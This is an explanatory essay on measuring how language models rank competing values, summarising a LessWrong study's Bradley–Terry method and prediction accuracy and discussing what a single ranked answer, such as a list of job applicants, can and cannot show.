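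Tim's LessWrong post *brief explorations in llm value rankings* uses 43,960 requests from an earlier dataset. Each request sets two values against each other and nudges the model towards one of them. In one example, a volunteer on a police investigation asks how to recover deleted files, which pits "legal justice" against "experience sharing" and favours the former. The post adds a term for this slant to the Bradley–Terry model, much like the position term for pairs. Without it, a value that the questions happened to favour would look stronger than it is. However, a single term can only correct for the average slant, and some questions are more slanted than others.

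To test the rankings, Tim fitted the statistical model to 90% of the questions and predicted the rest, repeating this 50 times. The predictions were right 88.1% of the time for Grok-4, 85.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 62.4% for o4-mini. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the rankings are fairly informative for the first two models but weak for o4-mini. Each of the 3,302 values appears in only about 27 questions on average, which is far too few to tell which of two neighbouring values ranks higher.

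Another test used longer conversations, in which an AI auditor probed 20 pairs of values in the four models with the most predictable choices. Within each model, the higher-ranked value tended to show up more strongly in the conversation. Most of the pairs had large gaps in their scores, so the test supports the broad order more than the order of values with similar scores. Tim, who calls the post an interim note, similarly trusts the rankings where the predictions are accurate and the gap is large.

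### What one answer supports

After asking a model once, a person can accurately report the order it gave for that wording and setting. The report should include the setting because Trhlik and colleagues found that a model may rank countries differently for a video script than for a plain question. It should also include the answer format, because the value rankings that Chetvergov and colleagues derived from ratings only loosely matched those from free text.

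One list does not show how consistently a model produces that order. A model that puts honesty above kindness in 51% of runs can produce the same list as one that does so in 99%. One list also cannot settle which of two close values the model puts first more often. Suppose someone considers every share from 0 to 100% equally likely for how often the model puts honesty above kindness. Seeing one list with honesty above kindness raises the probability that the model does this in more than half of runs from 50% to 75%. If the person already knows that the share is between 40% and 60%, and considers every share in that range equally likely, the same list raises the probability only to 55%.

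The spread of a model's rankings across repeated runs matters as well as the average, because a user receives only one answer. A company that asks a chatbot once to rank its job applicants acts on that list. If applicant A comes first in 60% of runs and applicant B in 40%, the model favours A on average, but about two in five companies asking the same question would get a list with B at the top.

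The spread that matters to users also depends on how they ask. Many people paste names in alphabetical order, so a bias towards early items would repeatedly help the same applicants. If an experimenter shuffles the names and publishes only the average, the published result won't show that advantage, even though it still affects applicants whose names are listed alphabetically.
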